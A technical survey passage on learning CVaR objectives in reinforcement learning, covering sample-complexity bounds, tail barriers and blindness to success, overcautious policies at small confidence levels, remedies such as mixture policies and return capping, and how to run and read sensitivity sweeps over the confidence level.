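Nested CVaR can be far more expensive to learn. Du, Wang and Huang (2022), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm for it whose regret over K episodes of H steps is at most proportional to

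min{ 1/√w, 1/√(α^(H−1)) } × HS√(KHA)/α

again apart from a logarithm. Here w is the smallest nonzero probability with which any policy reaches any state at any given step. If w is extremely small, the second term in the braces applies, and the bound grows as 1/α^((H+1)/2). The number of episodes that a related algorithm needs to find a nearly optimal policy then grows as 1/α^(H+1).

For α = 0.05 and H = 5, this is 64 million times the value at α = 1. If every reachable state has a probability of at least 1 in 1,000, the multiplier is at most 400,000. Du and colleagues also prove lower bounds showing that some problems are this sensitive to α or w. In one such problem, the number of episodes must grow as 1/α^(H−1), which is 160,000 for the same α and H.

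The exponent comes from the same repeated reweighting that makes nested CVaR so cautious. At α = 0.05, each step can multiply an outcome's weight by up to 20, so after four transitions, a state that the agent reaches once in 160,000 episodes can count as if the agent always reached it. The agent has to learn the right action there despite visiting the state so rarely.

Du and colleagues also test their algorithm at α = 0.05, 0.1 and 0.15. They report that regret increases with α and say that this matches their theory, but their upper bound decreases as α increases. Regret in one environment can rise while a worst-case bound falls, so the results don't contradict the bound, but they don't confirm how it depends on α either. Little of the rise comes from a change in the regret per wrong action. In their environment, a wrong action adds 0.392 to regret per step at α = 0.05 and 0.397 at α = 0.15,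 so an agent that always chose wrongly would have only about 1% more regret at the higher level.

A simulator that can start from any state avoids most of the compounding. Deng, Khan and Zou (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, study this case for problems with a discount factor γ, where 1/(1 − γ) acts as the horizon. They prove that a number of samples growing as 1/α² is enough, and that in the worst case it must grow at least as fast as 1/α when α is small. At α = 0.05, these rates give factors of 400 and 20. Neither exponent depends on the horizon, because the learner can sample a rare state directly instead of waiting to reach it.

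The number of samples needed also stops rising once α is small enough. When α is no greater than the smallest nonzero transition probability p, nested CVaR depends only on the worst possible next state. Deng and colleagues show that the number of samples needed then grows only as SA/p, up to logarithmic factors, however small α is. If p is 0.001, each state-action pair needs on the order of 1,000 samples, whether α is 0.001 or one in a million, because the learner only has to see each possible next state once.

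In practice, p is usually unknown. Du and colleagues point out that a learner cannot easily tell whether a next state it has never seen is impossible or just rare. They therefore leave open the problem of when such a learner has seen enough to stop.

### Sampling directly from the tail

Another way to reduce the number of episodes that static CVaR needs is to sample more of them from the worst fraction α. Greenberg and colleagues prove that if all N episodes in a batch came from this fraction, the variance of the CVaR policy gradient would be at most α times its usual value. At α = 0.05, 400 such episodes would be at least as informative as 8,000 ordinary ones, which would recover the whole factor of 1/α that the method loses by discarding episodes.

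The proof uses importance sampling, which corrects for drawing episodes from a different distribution. Drawing only from the tail makes each tail episode 1/α times as likely, so the method multiplies its contribution by α to keep the average gradient the same. The variance depends on the square of the contribution, which introduces a factor of α². The higher sampling rate cancels one factor of α, so the variance is at most α times its original value.

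The result requires the exact VaR and a way to sample from the tail, and a learner has neither. Greenberg and colleagues approximate tail sampling by changing conditions they control in the simulator, such as how often the car ahead brakes hard. They also keep the correction weights between 1/5 and 5 for numerical stability, although exact tail sampling at α = 0.05 would need a weight of 1/20. The actual gain is therefore smaller than 1/α.

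Even perfect tail sampling does not help if all the episodes in the tail have the same return, because their return then equals VaR and each episode has a weight of zero.

### Tail barriers and blindness to success

Greenberg and colleagues say that a policy has a β-tail barrier if the worst fraction β of its episodes all have the same return. If β is greater than α, the true gradient of CVaR is zero.

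Suppose that 25% of episodes time out and return 0, while the rest return more. A batch of 400 contains about 100 timeouts. At α = 0.05, VaR is the 20th-lowest return, which is 0. Each timeout's weight is its return minus VaR, 0 − 0 = 0. The method drops the other episodes because their returns are above VaR, so the update is zero however high those returns are.

The learner then keeps the same policy and draws its next batch from the same distribution, so the same thing almost certainly happens again. Greenberg and colleagues call this blindness to success. Good episodes occur, but they never fall in the worst fraction, so the learner never learns from them. Without a barrier, the method still ignores good episodes, but it can improve by avoiding the worst of the bad ones.

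A nonzero update requires an unusual batch. In the example, at most 19 of the 400 episodes may be timeouts, although the expected number is 100. Greenberg and colleagues bound the chance that this happens at least once in n training steps:

P(escape within n steps) ≤ n · exp(−2N(β − α)²)

For β = 0.25, α = 0.05 and N = 400, the exponent is −32, so the chance of escape over 1,000,000 steps is below 1 in 10 million. The next table gives the bound for other levels and for a run of 250 steps, with the same β and N.

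| Level α | Bound for 250 steps | Bound for 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 in a trillion | 1.3 in 100 million |
| 0.1 | 4 in a million | 1.5% |
| 0.15 | 8% | none (the formula gives 335) |
| 0.2 | none (the formula gives 34) | none (the formula gives 135,000) |

At α = 0.15, the bound for a million steps is far above 1, so it does not limit the chance of escape. A direct calculation from the binomial distribution gives a chance of about 4 in 10 million per step. This adds up to about 1 in 10,000 over 250 steps and one in three over a million, so a typical run would still be stuck. Escape here means only that a single batch produces a nonzero update, which may not change the policy enough to remove the barrier.

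Larger batches make escape less likely. They bring the share of timeouts in each batch closer to 25%, so the learner's gradient estimate gets closer to the true gradient, which is zero.

The theorem applies to the CVaR policy gradient. The algorithm that Wang et al. and Chen analyse can learn under any return distribution, including one with a tail barrier, because it uses every episode to estimate transition probabilities and tries actions for which it has little data. Blindness to success therefore comes from the training method and is not inevitable when optimising CVaR. But Greenberg et al. report similar limitations in agents with distributional critics, so replacing the policy gradient does not always solve the problem.

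Exact barriers require many episodes with identical returns, which is common when rewards take only a few values. Luo and Delage note that work on CVaR often overlooks the problem by assuming continuous rewards. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) describes a vanishing gradient in a maze at the start of training, when the policy is still random. *Return Capping* (2025) also describes blindness and vanishing gradients as most likely early in training. *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (2026), which trains agents to decide when to stop a random process, identifies blindness to success in the standard gradient and includes annealing in its method.

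A designer can estimate β by running the current policy and measuring the fraction of episodes that share the lowest return. Setting α above β generally makes the true gradient nonzero, but β can be very high. In the Guarded Maze, a navigation task used by Greenberg and colleagues, the barrier covers as many as 90% of episodes during training, so α would have to exceed 0.9, which is almost risk-neutral. The barrier's width depends on how often the current policy fails in the same way, which is unrelated to how much risk the finished agent should take.

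## Training failures and excessive caution at very small levels

Training an agent directly at a small α can go wrong in three ways. The agent may learn nothing useful. Training may be unstable, so that some runs succeed and others fail with the same settings. Or the agent may learn a policy that works but is more cautious than its objective warrants. The mean return is low in all three cases, so it does not show which has occurred.

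### No learning in the Guarded Maze

The Guarded Maze of Greenberg and colleagues is an 8 × 8 maze with a short and a long route to a target. Reaching the target earns 16 points, and each step deducts 1 point, up to a total of 32. The short route crosses a zone where a guard is present in 20% of episodes. When the guard is there, an agent that crosses loses a random amount drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of 32. The agent observes its own position but not the guard.

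The short route has the higher mean return because its expected charge, 0.2 × 32 = 6.4, is less than the extra cost of the long route. At α = 0.05 the long route is better, because the worst 5% of short-route episodes all involve a guard and have an average charge of about 76.

Greenberg and colleagues ran the plain CVaR policy gradient for 250 updates at α = 0.05, with 400 episodes per batch. At first, about 70% of episodes reached the target by the short route and about 10% by the long one. Episodes with a large charge fell in the worst 5%, so the agent soon learned to avoid the short route. The share of long-route episodes then rose, reaching 50% around the 15th batch, but none of them was among the worst 20 in its batch. From about the tenth batch, the agent usually met no guard and never reached the target in any of the worst 20 episodes. These episodes all returned exactly −32, so the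 update was zero.

The policy keeps changing for a while because the optimiser carries momentum from earlier updates, but those updates favoured staying away from the guard. The trained agent never reaches the target.

Larger batches do not solve the problem either, because they still leave the long route out of the tail, as the blindness theorem implies. Starting from a trained risk-neutral policy also fails because it only reinforces the short route.

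Greenberg and colleagues repeated the test with a distributional critic that learns a fixed set of quantiles. The table compares the agents. CeSoR, their own method, combines annealing with extra sampling of risky conditions.

| Agent | Mean return | CVaR at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral policy gradient | 4 | −63 |
| Risk-neutral quantile critic | 3 | −73 |
| CVaR policy gradient | −32 | −32 |
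| Quantile critic, CVaR in training and testing | −32 | −32 |
| Quantile critic, CVaR in testing only | −32 | −39 |
| CeSoR | 2 | −7 |

The quantile critic trained for CVaR got the same returns as the CVaR policy gradient, even though a critic can learn from good episodes. The critic estimates returns under the current policy, so if that policy seldom follows the long route to the end, the estimates for the first steps of the route are no higher than for staying put.

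### Unstable training

In other tasks, the same method succeeds with one random seed and fails with another. *ACREL* (Godbout, Raparthy and colleagues, 2021) used a grid in which the agent starts near a pool of lava and has 40 steps to reach a goal. The reward is −0.035 for each step, 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling into the lava. With probability 0.1, a random action replaces the one the agent chose.

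They trained an implicit quantile network at α = 1, 0.04 and 0.01, with ten runs at each level. A run counts as a failure if the agent walks to a wall and waits there until time runs out, which returns −1.4. Even walking straight into the lava returns about −1.07, so waiting is a mistake at every level. The table gives the number of failures at each level.

| Method and training length | α = 1 | α = 0.04 | α = 0.01 |
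|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile network, 5 million steps | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Quantile network, 10 million steps | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| ACReL, 5 million steps | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Doubling the training reduced the failures at α = 0.01 from eight to three. At α = 0.04, failures rose from two to three, a change too small to mean anything with ten runs.

These counts are only weak evidence that the small level caused the failures. At 5 million steps, four of the ten risk-neutral runs (α = 1) had also failed, compared with eight at α = 0.01. If the two failure rates were equal, a gap this large would still arise about one time in six. Godbout and colleagues suspect that exploration is part of the problem. The agent observes only its coordinates and has to find the goal by chance the first time, so an unlucky run may learn only to avoid the lava.

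The effect of the level is clearer in a second version of the task, where actions are random 5% of the time. Godbout and colleagues calculated the optimal policies for this version and found that α = 0.04 and α = 0.01 have the same optimal path, so the smaller level could not have improved the policy. The quantile network learned the task at 0.04 but not at 0.01.

Godbout and colleagues propose ACReL, which avoids training on the tail. The agent maximises its mean return while a second learner plays the adversary of Chow and colleagues, altering the transition probabilities within a limit of 1/α per episode. ACReL did not fail more often at the small levels, but it needs a simulator that lets the adversary read and alter those probabilities.

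Errors in the estimate of VaR are another source of instability. Wu, Lei and Huang (2026), in *Adaptive Finite-Budget Training for CVaR Risk-Aware Q-Learning*, study a method for nested CVaR that counts losses instead of returns. For each state and action, it keeps a running estimate y of VaR. When a sampled loss x is greater than y, the value that the method learns from is

y + (x − y)/α

At α = 0.2 this equals 5x − 4y, so if y is too low by 1, the result is too high by 4. At α = 0.05 it is too high by 19, and at α = 0.01 by 99. Small errors in y do little harm on average, because only about a fraction α of losses exceed an accurate VaR. But if y is far too low, most losses exceed it, and nearly the whole amplified error enters the value estimates. Those estimates feed into the losses at other states, so the VaR that y should match also changes.

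When Wu and colleagues made y adjust very slowly, every run diverged at two of the step scales they tried. Pulling y towards the sampled losses during the first 5% of training prevented divergence at every scale tested.

Wu and colleagues tested levels from 0.1 to 0.5 on daily Bitcoin trading. They measured the average mismatch between each learned value and the value recomputed from the data. Across the levels, this error ranged from 0.19 to 0.67 with several settings fixed by hand, and from 0.17 to 0.40 when the method calibrated those settings itself. They do not say which levels had the largest errors, so the ranges do not confirm that smaller levels are worse. The stronger amplification at 0.05 and 0.01, which they did not test, follows from the formula.

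### Telling excessive caution from correct risk aversion

A risk-averse agent should give up some mean return, so a low mean is not evidence of excessive caution. The agent is too cautious if a less cautious policy has a higher CVaR at the level the agent was trained on, because the extra caution then does not improve the training objective.

In the driving task of Greenberg and colleagues, the agent follows another car for 30 seconds and tries to stay close without hitting it. The leading car makes 20 random decisions per episode and brakes hard with probability 0.002 each time, so hard braking occurs in about 4% of episodes. The training level is α = 0.01, so at most three episodes in each batch of 400 change the policy.

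The CVaR policy gradient learned to stay much too far behind the other car. The risk-neutral agent drove closer and had occasional accidents but still had a higher CVaR at α = 0.01, so risk aversion does not justify the extra distance. Greenberg and colleagues say that the plain CVaR method failed to learn a reasonable policy here, so the distance probably reflects poor training. CeSoR kept a safe but shorter distance, avoided the accidents and had a 28% lower CVaR cost than the baselines.

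Comparing with the risk-neutral agent is not always enough. In a third task, the agent chooses each minute to run between three and ten servers, and is penalized for both the servers it runs and the time users wait. About three requests arrive per second, and each server handles about one per second. Demand suddenly doubles once in every 72 one-hour episodes on average. A new server takes two minutes to start. The training level is again 0.01.

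The agent trained with the CVaR policy gradient always ran eight servers, enough to handle a peak without a long queue. The other agents ran fewer and added more when demand rose. The table converts the cost differences that Greenberg and colleagues report into an index, with CeSoR at 100.

| Agent | Usual number of servers | Mean cost | CVaR of cost at α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral policy gradient | 4 | 93 | 179 |
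| CVaR policy gradient | 8 | 149 | 120 |
| CeSoR | 5 | 100 | 100 |

Running eight servers is excessively cautious, because CeSoR runs fewer and has both a lower mean cost and a lower CVaR of cost. CeSoR also does better in episodes both with and without a peak. Compared only with the risk-neutral agent, running eight servers looks like a reasonable trade, since the mean cost is 60% higher but the CVaR of cost is a third lower.

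Similarly, staying put in the Guarded Maze is too cautious only because the long route is available. Staying has a CVaR of −32, which is better than the −63 of the risk-neutral agent's short route but worse than the long route's −7.

The result of the test also depends on the level. Without a charge, the short route returns about 10.4, the risk-neutral agent's mean of 4 plus the average charge of 6.4. At α = 0.2, every episode in the tail involves a guard and the average charge in the tail is 32, so the short route has a CVaR of about −22, which is better than staying put. The two options have equal CVaR at α of about 0.14. An agent trained at α = 0.2 that stayed put would fail the test even against the risk-neutral policy.

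A designer can prove that a policy is too cautious by finding a less cautious one that performs better, but a failed search does not prove that the caution is warranted. The search can be widened to include policies trained at larger levels and simple hand-written ones. In small problems, the designer can calculate the optimum. Godbout and colleagues did this for the lava grid and found that both of their methods learned slightly overcautious paths at α = 0.01. They found the same at α = 1, so a small level is not the only cause of excessive caution.

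The comparison also needs many test episodes: at α = 0.01, one additional accident in 1,000 could reverse the ranking.

### Remedies that keep the small level

A designer with good reason to want a small α can keep it and change how the agent learns. Mixture policies, return capping and quantile gradients all let the agent learn from episodes that the plain method discards.

*Mixture policies.* The method in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* combines a risk-neutral policy πⁿ with an adjustable policy π′:

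π(a|s) = w(s) π′(a|s) + (1 − w(s)) πⁿ(a|s)

The weight w(s), between 0 and 1, is the probability of following the adjustable policy π′ in state s. The CVaR policy gradient trains π′ and w, while the risk-neutral policy πⁿ learns from all stored episodes. The risk-neutral policy helps more episodes reach the goal, so the worst fraction α no longer consists entirely of identical failures.

One test uses a smaller maze at α = 0.1, with 50 episodes per batch. The reward is −1 per step and 10 at the goal, and an episode ends after 100 steps. One cell on the short route adds noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 30. The plain CVaR policy gradient was zero for most of training, and the agent learned nothing useful. This failure is worse than the one in the Guarded Maze because timing out returns −100, while the short route has a CVaR of about −50, so even the risk-neutral policy does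 better than timing out at α = 0.1.

The mixture policy learned the long route. It mostly followed π′ near the start, where the two routes separate, and the risk-neutral policy πⁿ elsewhere. In this test, πⁿ was the known optimal policy, which a designer would not usually have.

In Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, landing on the right half of the ground adds noise to the return. At α = 0.1, the mixture policy achieved about the same mean return as a risk-neutral agent but landed on the left more often. Two types of agent with distributional critics did not learn a reasonable policy at this level. In two simulated walking tasks at α = 0.2, the plain method stayed near the starting point, while the mixture policy walked away from the noisy region. In the driving task at α = 0.05, the mixture policy had a higher mean and CVaR than the plain method, but CeSoR did slightly better than the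 mixture policy.

The mixture method suits tasks where the risk-neutral action is also the right cautious action in most states. Its performance also depends on how the risk-neutral part is trained. In Lunar Lander, training that part first and then freezing it led to a worse risk-averse policy, possibly because its training had included few states along the cautious path.

*Return Capping* keeps every episode but lowers any return above a cap C to C, then maximises the mean of the capped returns. If C equals the VaR of the policy with the highest CVaR at level α, any policy that maximises this mean also maximises CVaR. This is because no policy has a higher average in its worst fraction α than the best CVaR policy, and all of that policy's other episodes reach the cap, which is the most a capped return can be.

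Successful episodes now contribute to learning as long as the cap is higher than a failed episode's return. In the Guarded Maze, reaching the target would be worth no more than staying put with a cap of −32, but 12 points more with a cap of −20.

The correct cap is unknown before training, so the method gradually moves the cap, C, towards the current policy's VaR. It also sets a minimum for C, slightly above the CVaR of a policy that does nothing. The CVaR of any policy is a safe minimum, because it cannot exceed the CVaR of the best policy, which cannot exceed that policy's VaR. Setting the minimum slightly higher assumes that the best policy's VaR is at least that high. If the cap is too high, differences between good episodes count and the agent becomes less cautious than α implies. A cap above every possible return would make it risk-neutral.

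One of the test tasks in *Return Capping*, run at α = 0.2, is a game in which the agent starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each with an 80% chance of winning. Betting everything each time gives the highest mean but loses all the tokens in 74% of games. The do-nothing policy never bets and so makes no profit, whereas a good CVaR policy should make a profit even in its worst games. The paper reports that its method consistently outperforms the baselines across its test tasks.

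*Quantile gradients.* CVaR at level α is the average of VaR over all levels from 0 to α. Luo and Delage use this fact to estimate the same objective in two ways and take a weighted sum:

(1 − ω) · CVaR_α + ω · (average of VaR_β for β between 0 and α)

The two terms are equal, so the weight ω does not change which policy is best. For the first term, the plain policy gradient uses the worst episodes. For the second, a critic learns the quantiles of the return from each reward and the quantiles at the next state, so good episodes also affect the policy. Luo and Delage can reduce ω to zero during training, leaving the plain method for the final updates. They have not proved that the quantile part converges from an arbitrary starting point.

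The comparison of the methods used ten runs per task, with 20 episodes per batch. The maze is similar to the smaller one above. In the pendulum task, the agent balances a pole on a cart, and rewards become noisy when the cart is on one side.

| Task and level | Plain CVaR policy gradient | Mixture policy | Return capping | Quantile gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, α = 0.1 | no useful policy | not tested | high return, but the long route only in some runs | stable use of the long route |
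| Lunar Lander, α = 0.2 | slow to improve | slightly better than plain | high return, less consistent in landing left | lands left almost always, highest CVaR |
| Pendulum, α = 0.2 | slow, but avoids the noisy side | faster than plain, slower than the rest | high return, but does not reliably avoid the noisy side | high return and avoids the noisy side |

In the maze, Luo and Delage gave return capping the correct cap, so a poor estimate of the cap cannot explain why some runs missed the long route. Even with the correct objective, a learner that maximises the mean can settle on an inferior policy.

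The small batches put the plain method at a disadvantage, because with 20 episodes, at most one changes the policy at α = 0.1 and at most three at α = 0.2. The comparison therefore shows which methods work when there are few tail episodes, but it does not test the level of 0.01 at which the driving and server agents became too cautious. Luo and Delage also chose tasks in which cautious behaviour is easy to recognise. They left out the two walking tasks because an agent can earn a high return while wandering near the start, which makes it hard to tell whether it is avoiding risk.

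## Sensitivity sweeps and trade-off curves

The definition of CVaR and the theorems about learning it don't determine which confidence level α to use, so designers often train at several levels and compare the results. Reinforcement learning researchers usually call this a sweep. Liu and colleagues name this kind of sensitivity analysis, along with regulation, as a typical way to set α in fields that use CVaR.

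### How a sweep works

The training level is the α in the objective that a policy learns from. The evaluation level is the α at which the designer scores the finished policy. A sweep varies the training level and keeps the evaluation level fixed:

1. Choose a grid of training levels that includes α = 1, such as 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05.
2. Train several policies at each level, each with a different random seed.
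3. Run every policy for the same number of new test episodes. Compute its mean return and its CVaR at one or more fixed evaluation levels.
4. Plot the mean against the CVaR.
5. Drop every dominated policy, meaning one that some other policy beats on both measures.
6. Show the remaining policies to the person responsible for the decision, who chooses one.

The policies left after step 5 form the mean–CVaR frontier. Connecting them with a line gives a trade-off curve, which shows how much mean return falls with each improvement in the tail. The person choosing a policy can compare average and bad episodes directly, so they don't need to understand α.

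If the designer will deploy one of the trained policies, each seed's policy is a separate candidate and needs its own point on the plot. If they plan to retrain at the chosen level, the average over seeds and its standard error are more useful.

In *WCSAC*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021) published enough data to draw such a curve, but for the CVaR of a safety cost instead of return. A simulated agent drives to a goal and incurs a cost of 1 for every step it spends in a hazardous area. Their method maximises return while keeping the CVaR of cost below 15. They trained it at three CVaR levels with three seeds each, and ran 100 test episodes per seed. For comparison, they tested SAC, a standard method that ignores the cost, and two methods that limit only the mean cost.

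| Agent | Mean return | Mean cost | Mean cost in the worst 10% of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no limit on cost | 0.97 | 21.7 | 56.5 |
| CPO, limit on mean cost | 0.84 | 16.3 | 58.3 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, limit on mean cost | 0.27 | 14.3 | 141.8 |
| CVaR limit, α = 0.9 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 31.4 |
| CVaR limit, α = 0.5 | 0.19 | 1.8 | 17.9 |
| CVaR limit, α = 0.1 | −0.43 | 1.4 | 14.3 |

The last column uses the same evaluation level for every agent. The frontier of return against this tail cost consists of SAC and the three agents with a CVaR limit. SAC-Lagrangian is excluded because the agent trained at 0.9 has a higher return and a lower tail cost, and CPO is excluded because SAC does better on both.

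Lowering α from 0.9 to 0.5 reduces the tail cost by 13.5 and the return by 0.37. Lowering it further to 0.1 reduces the tail cost by only 3.6 and the return by 0.62, so the second reduction in α loses about six times as much return per unit of tail cost avoided.

In the table, the mean cost at α = 0.1 is 1.4, about a tenth of the tail cost of 14.3, so almost all the cost occurs in the worst tenth of episodes. For a policy like this, keeping CVaR at 0.1 below 15 is the same as keeping the mean cost below 1.5. A designer might have reached a similar trade-off by tightening the limit on the mean instead of lowering α.

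The tail costs are uncertain because each is an average over only 30 episodes. Yang and colleagues pooled the episodes from all three seeds, so a single bad training run could account for most of an agent's tail.

### Scores that rise by construction

A sweep gives misleading results if the designer scores each policy at the confidence level used to train it. Raising the evaluation level adds better outcomes to the average, so any policy's CVaR stays the same or rises.

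The policy with 100 episodes in the first section has a CVaR of −40 at α = 0.05 and 7 at α = 1. If every run in a sweep produced this policy, the training level would make no difference, but runs scored at their own training levels would still appear to improve as α rose. This would happen even with perfect training, because the CVaR of every policy rises with α, and so the best achievable CVaR does too.

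Liu and colleagues report two sets of scores for a language model that takes α as an input. One set uses a fixed evaluation level of 0.2, and the other appears to use the model's current α setting. The table shows some of the scores for avoiding harmful answers, where higher is better.

| Model's setting of α | CVaR at 0.2 | CVaR at the model's own setting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 8.55 | 8.16 |
| 0.22 | 8.48 | 8.56 |
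| 0.34 | 7.12 | 8.67 |
| 0.46 | 6.12 | 8.74 |

The worst fifth of answers gets worse as α rises, although the scores in the last column make it appear to improve. Liu and colleagues legitimately use those scores to check that the model responds smoothly to its setting, but the scores would not show which setting is safest.

Many papers use only one level. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Distributional Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train agents from recorded data and use α = 0.1 for both training and evaluation in their main experiments. They chose this level because most recent work uses it. In a navigation task with a risky region, their agent has a mean return of −5.8 and a CVaR of −12.4, better than all six rivals on both measures, though only narrowly better than the closest. It would therefore be the only policy on the frontier, with no trade-off to decide.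 But this comparison is between methods, so it doesn't show what a different α would have achieved.

### The best level in different robot tasks

Xie, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets*, swept four CVaR levels on robots that don't know some physical properties of their environment. The tail is the worst fraction α of possible environments. In one task, a robot arm must insert a peg of unknown size into one of two boxes. The nearer box has a smaller hole, the farther one fits every peg, and the arm has time to try only one.

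They trained ten policies at each level with their method, SIRSA, and tested them on 20 new sets of environments. They sampled 50 environments from each set and recorded the lowest return. This worst-case measure is the same for every training level, so the scores are comparable. The table gives the averages and standard errors.

| Task | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
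| Peg insertion | 81.1 ± 3.3 | 83.4 ± 4.5 | 76.2 ± 4.4 | 73.5 ± 4.7 |
| Steering around an obstacle | 37.9 ± 0.2 | 37.9 ± 0.2 | 37.5 ± 0.2 | 37.4 ± 0.3 |
| Four-legged walking (Minitaur) | 169 ± 9 | 167 ± 9 | 150 ± 12 | 188 ± 8 |
| Running (Half-Cheetah) | 3742 ± 209 | 4126 ± 72 | 3583 ± 298 | 4146 ± 112 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that α = 0.5 is the best level for peg insertion. Its lead over α = 0.25 is 2.3, less than the standard error of either score, and its lead over α = 1 is 9.9, about 1.5 times the standard error of the difference. In the walking and running tasks, the risk-neutral agent has the best worst-case result.

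In peg insertion, the agent trained at α = 0.5 also has a higher mean return (109.5) than the one trained at α = 1 (103.1). With perfect training, no other level could give a higher mean return than α = 1, so the gap must come from chance or from how well the agents learned. The same may be true of the differences in the worst case.

The best level also depends on the training method. EPOpt, an older method that trains on the worst fraction α of all environments, scores 0 in peg insertion at α = 0.25, both on average and in the worst case. It gets its best worst-case score at α = 0.75. Someone who swept α only with EPOpt could reject 0.25 for this task, although SIRSA scores 81.1 there.

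In their main comparison, Xie and colleagues report each method at its best level, which tends to overstate the methods' performance. If four levels are equally good and their scores vary only by chance, the highest score will on average be about one standard error too high, or roughly 4 points in peg insertion. A designer can correct for this by training new policies at the chosen level with new seeds and reporting only the new scores.

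In *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Schubert, Rosenhahn and colleagues (2021) use sweeps to argue that a fixed level is a poor choice when conditions change, and they propose a rule that adjusts it automatically. Their first example is a grid world where wind can turn the agent towards lava. They calculated the distribution of returns for a light south wind, then used different levels to choose actions under other winds. They varied the level in steps of 0.1 and ran 100 episodes at each.

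| Wind | Level with the fewest failures | Lowest failure rate | Average failure rate | Highest failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light south | 0.4 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Strong south | 0.5 | 4% | 5% | 7% |
| Light north | 0.1 | 22% | 27% | 33% |
| Light east | 0.9 | 34% | 44% | 49% |

The paper's text doesn't match its table for the last two rows. The text gives 0.1 as the best level for the east wind and 0.9 for the north wind. In the first row, every level has a failure rate of zero, so 0.4 is no better than the others.

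Chance alone could explain the other differences. If ten levels all had a true failure rate of 27%, testing each for 100 episodes would typically give a gap of about 14 percentage points between the highest and lowest observed rates. The observed gap for the north wind is 11 points. For the east wind, the typical and observed gaps are both 15 points. It would take roughly 1,200 episodes per level to reliably distinguish a failure rate of 22% from one of 27%. The experiment therefore does not establish that the best level changes with the wind.

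Schubert and colleagues also trained two simulated robots, Ant and Hopper, while varying their mass and the friction of their feet by up to 20%. They compared agents trained at α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 with a risk-neutral agent, using five seeds for each. Among the three CVaR levels, 0.25 gave the highest return for Ant and 0.75 the lowest. The order was reversed for Hopper.

These scores are mean returns, so they measure how well each agent learned to walk, not how well it was protected against bad episodes. On Ant, the agent trained at 0.75 scored lower than the agents trained at 0.5 and at 1, a pattern that a steady trade-off between caution and reward cannot produce.

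A third task, walking over rough terrain, shows why a designer may need to plot failures as well as returns. The agents trained at 0.5 and 0.75 had the highest mean returns, but the agent with the automatic rule had a final failure rate a quarter of the risk-neutral agent's and a seventh of that of the agents with fixed levels. Training at a fixed level below 1 therefore led to more falls than risk-neutral training. The return in this task depends mainly on distance, so a few early falls can lower the mean as much as many late ones.

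### When information arrives late

Recent work on spacecraft landing finds that the best level depends on when the vehicle learns about the terrain. Patel, Al-Husseini and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Averse Lander Site Selection under Altitude-Limited Information*, simulate a lander that chooses a site while rocks and slopes gradually come into view. Nothing is trained: at each step, the lander calculates a CVaR score for every site it can still reach, using the formula

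score = μ − c(α) × σ

Here μ is the estimated quality of the site and σ is a measure of the detail still hidden. The multiplier c is 0.35 at α = 0.8 and 1.27 at α = 0.25. In the hardest setting, the initial quality estimates range from −10 to 10 and σ starts at 5, so a site the lander has learned nothing about loses 1.75 points at α = 0.8 and 6.4 points at α = 0.25.

Patel and colleagues compared CVaR levels by mean landing quality and by the first percentile, the quality that only 1% of landings fall below. In the hardest setting, the best level was 0.8 for a lander that heads straight for the highest-scoring site and 0.25 for one that also values flying over promising sites to see them better.

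The best level also depended on when the lander received information. In one version, it has received about half the hidden detail by the time it descends to a tenth of the altitude at which its sensors become useful, compared with only 22% in the other. Levels that were close to optimal in the first version were not optimal in the second, where the first percentile varied much more with α.

The lander can score its options in less than a tenth of a millisecond, so Patel and colleagues could test 1,000 maps, which makes noise less of a concern than in the robot sweeps. But the result applies to a simplified model of terrain and sensors, and a real mission would need its own sweep. A score based on an exponential penalty was less sensitive to its parameter than the CVaR score was to the confidence level.

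### Language models trained at five levels

Liu and colleagues tested an unusually complete grid of training and evaluation levels. Besides the model that takes α as an input, they trained separate versions of Pythia-70M, a small language model, at five fixed levels with five seeds each. For each test prompt, they sampled 64 answers and averaged the lowest 13, 26, 39 or 52 scores, corresponding to evaluation levels of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.

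In the Safe-RLHF task, the score measures how harmless an answer is, according to a learned model.

| Training level | Evaluated at 0.2 | At 0.4 | At 0.6 | At 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |
| 0.3 | 7.01 | 8.72 | 8.90 | 9.12 |
| 0.5 | 5.75 | 7.49 | 8.87 | 9.10 |
| 0.7 | 5.47 | 6.85 | 8.78 | 9.16 |
| 0.9 | 5.57 | 6.62 | 7.55 | 8.74 |

In the IMDB task, the model continues a film review, and the score is a classifier's probability that the text is positive.

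| Training level | Evaluated at 0.2 | At 0.4 | At 0.6 | At 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 0.7 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.89 |

Only scores in the same column can be validly compared. On Safe-RLHF, training at 0.1 beats training at 0.9 at every evaluation level, with 8.48 against 5.57 at 0.2 and 9.14 against 8.74 at 0.8. At evaluation level 0.8, the model trained at 0.1 is only 0.02 below the best score, so caution seems to reduce performance very little. On IMDB there is a trade-off, because training at 0.1 gives the best score at evaluation level 0.2 but the worst at 0.8, with 0.79 against 0.89 for training at 0.9.

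The IMDB trade-off is uncertain because scores vary widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of about 0.25. With five seeds per level, the gap of 0.10 is smaller than its standard error of 0.16.

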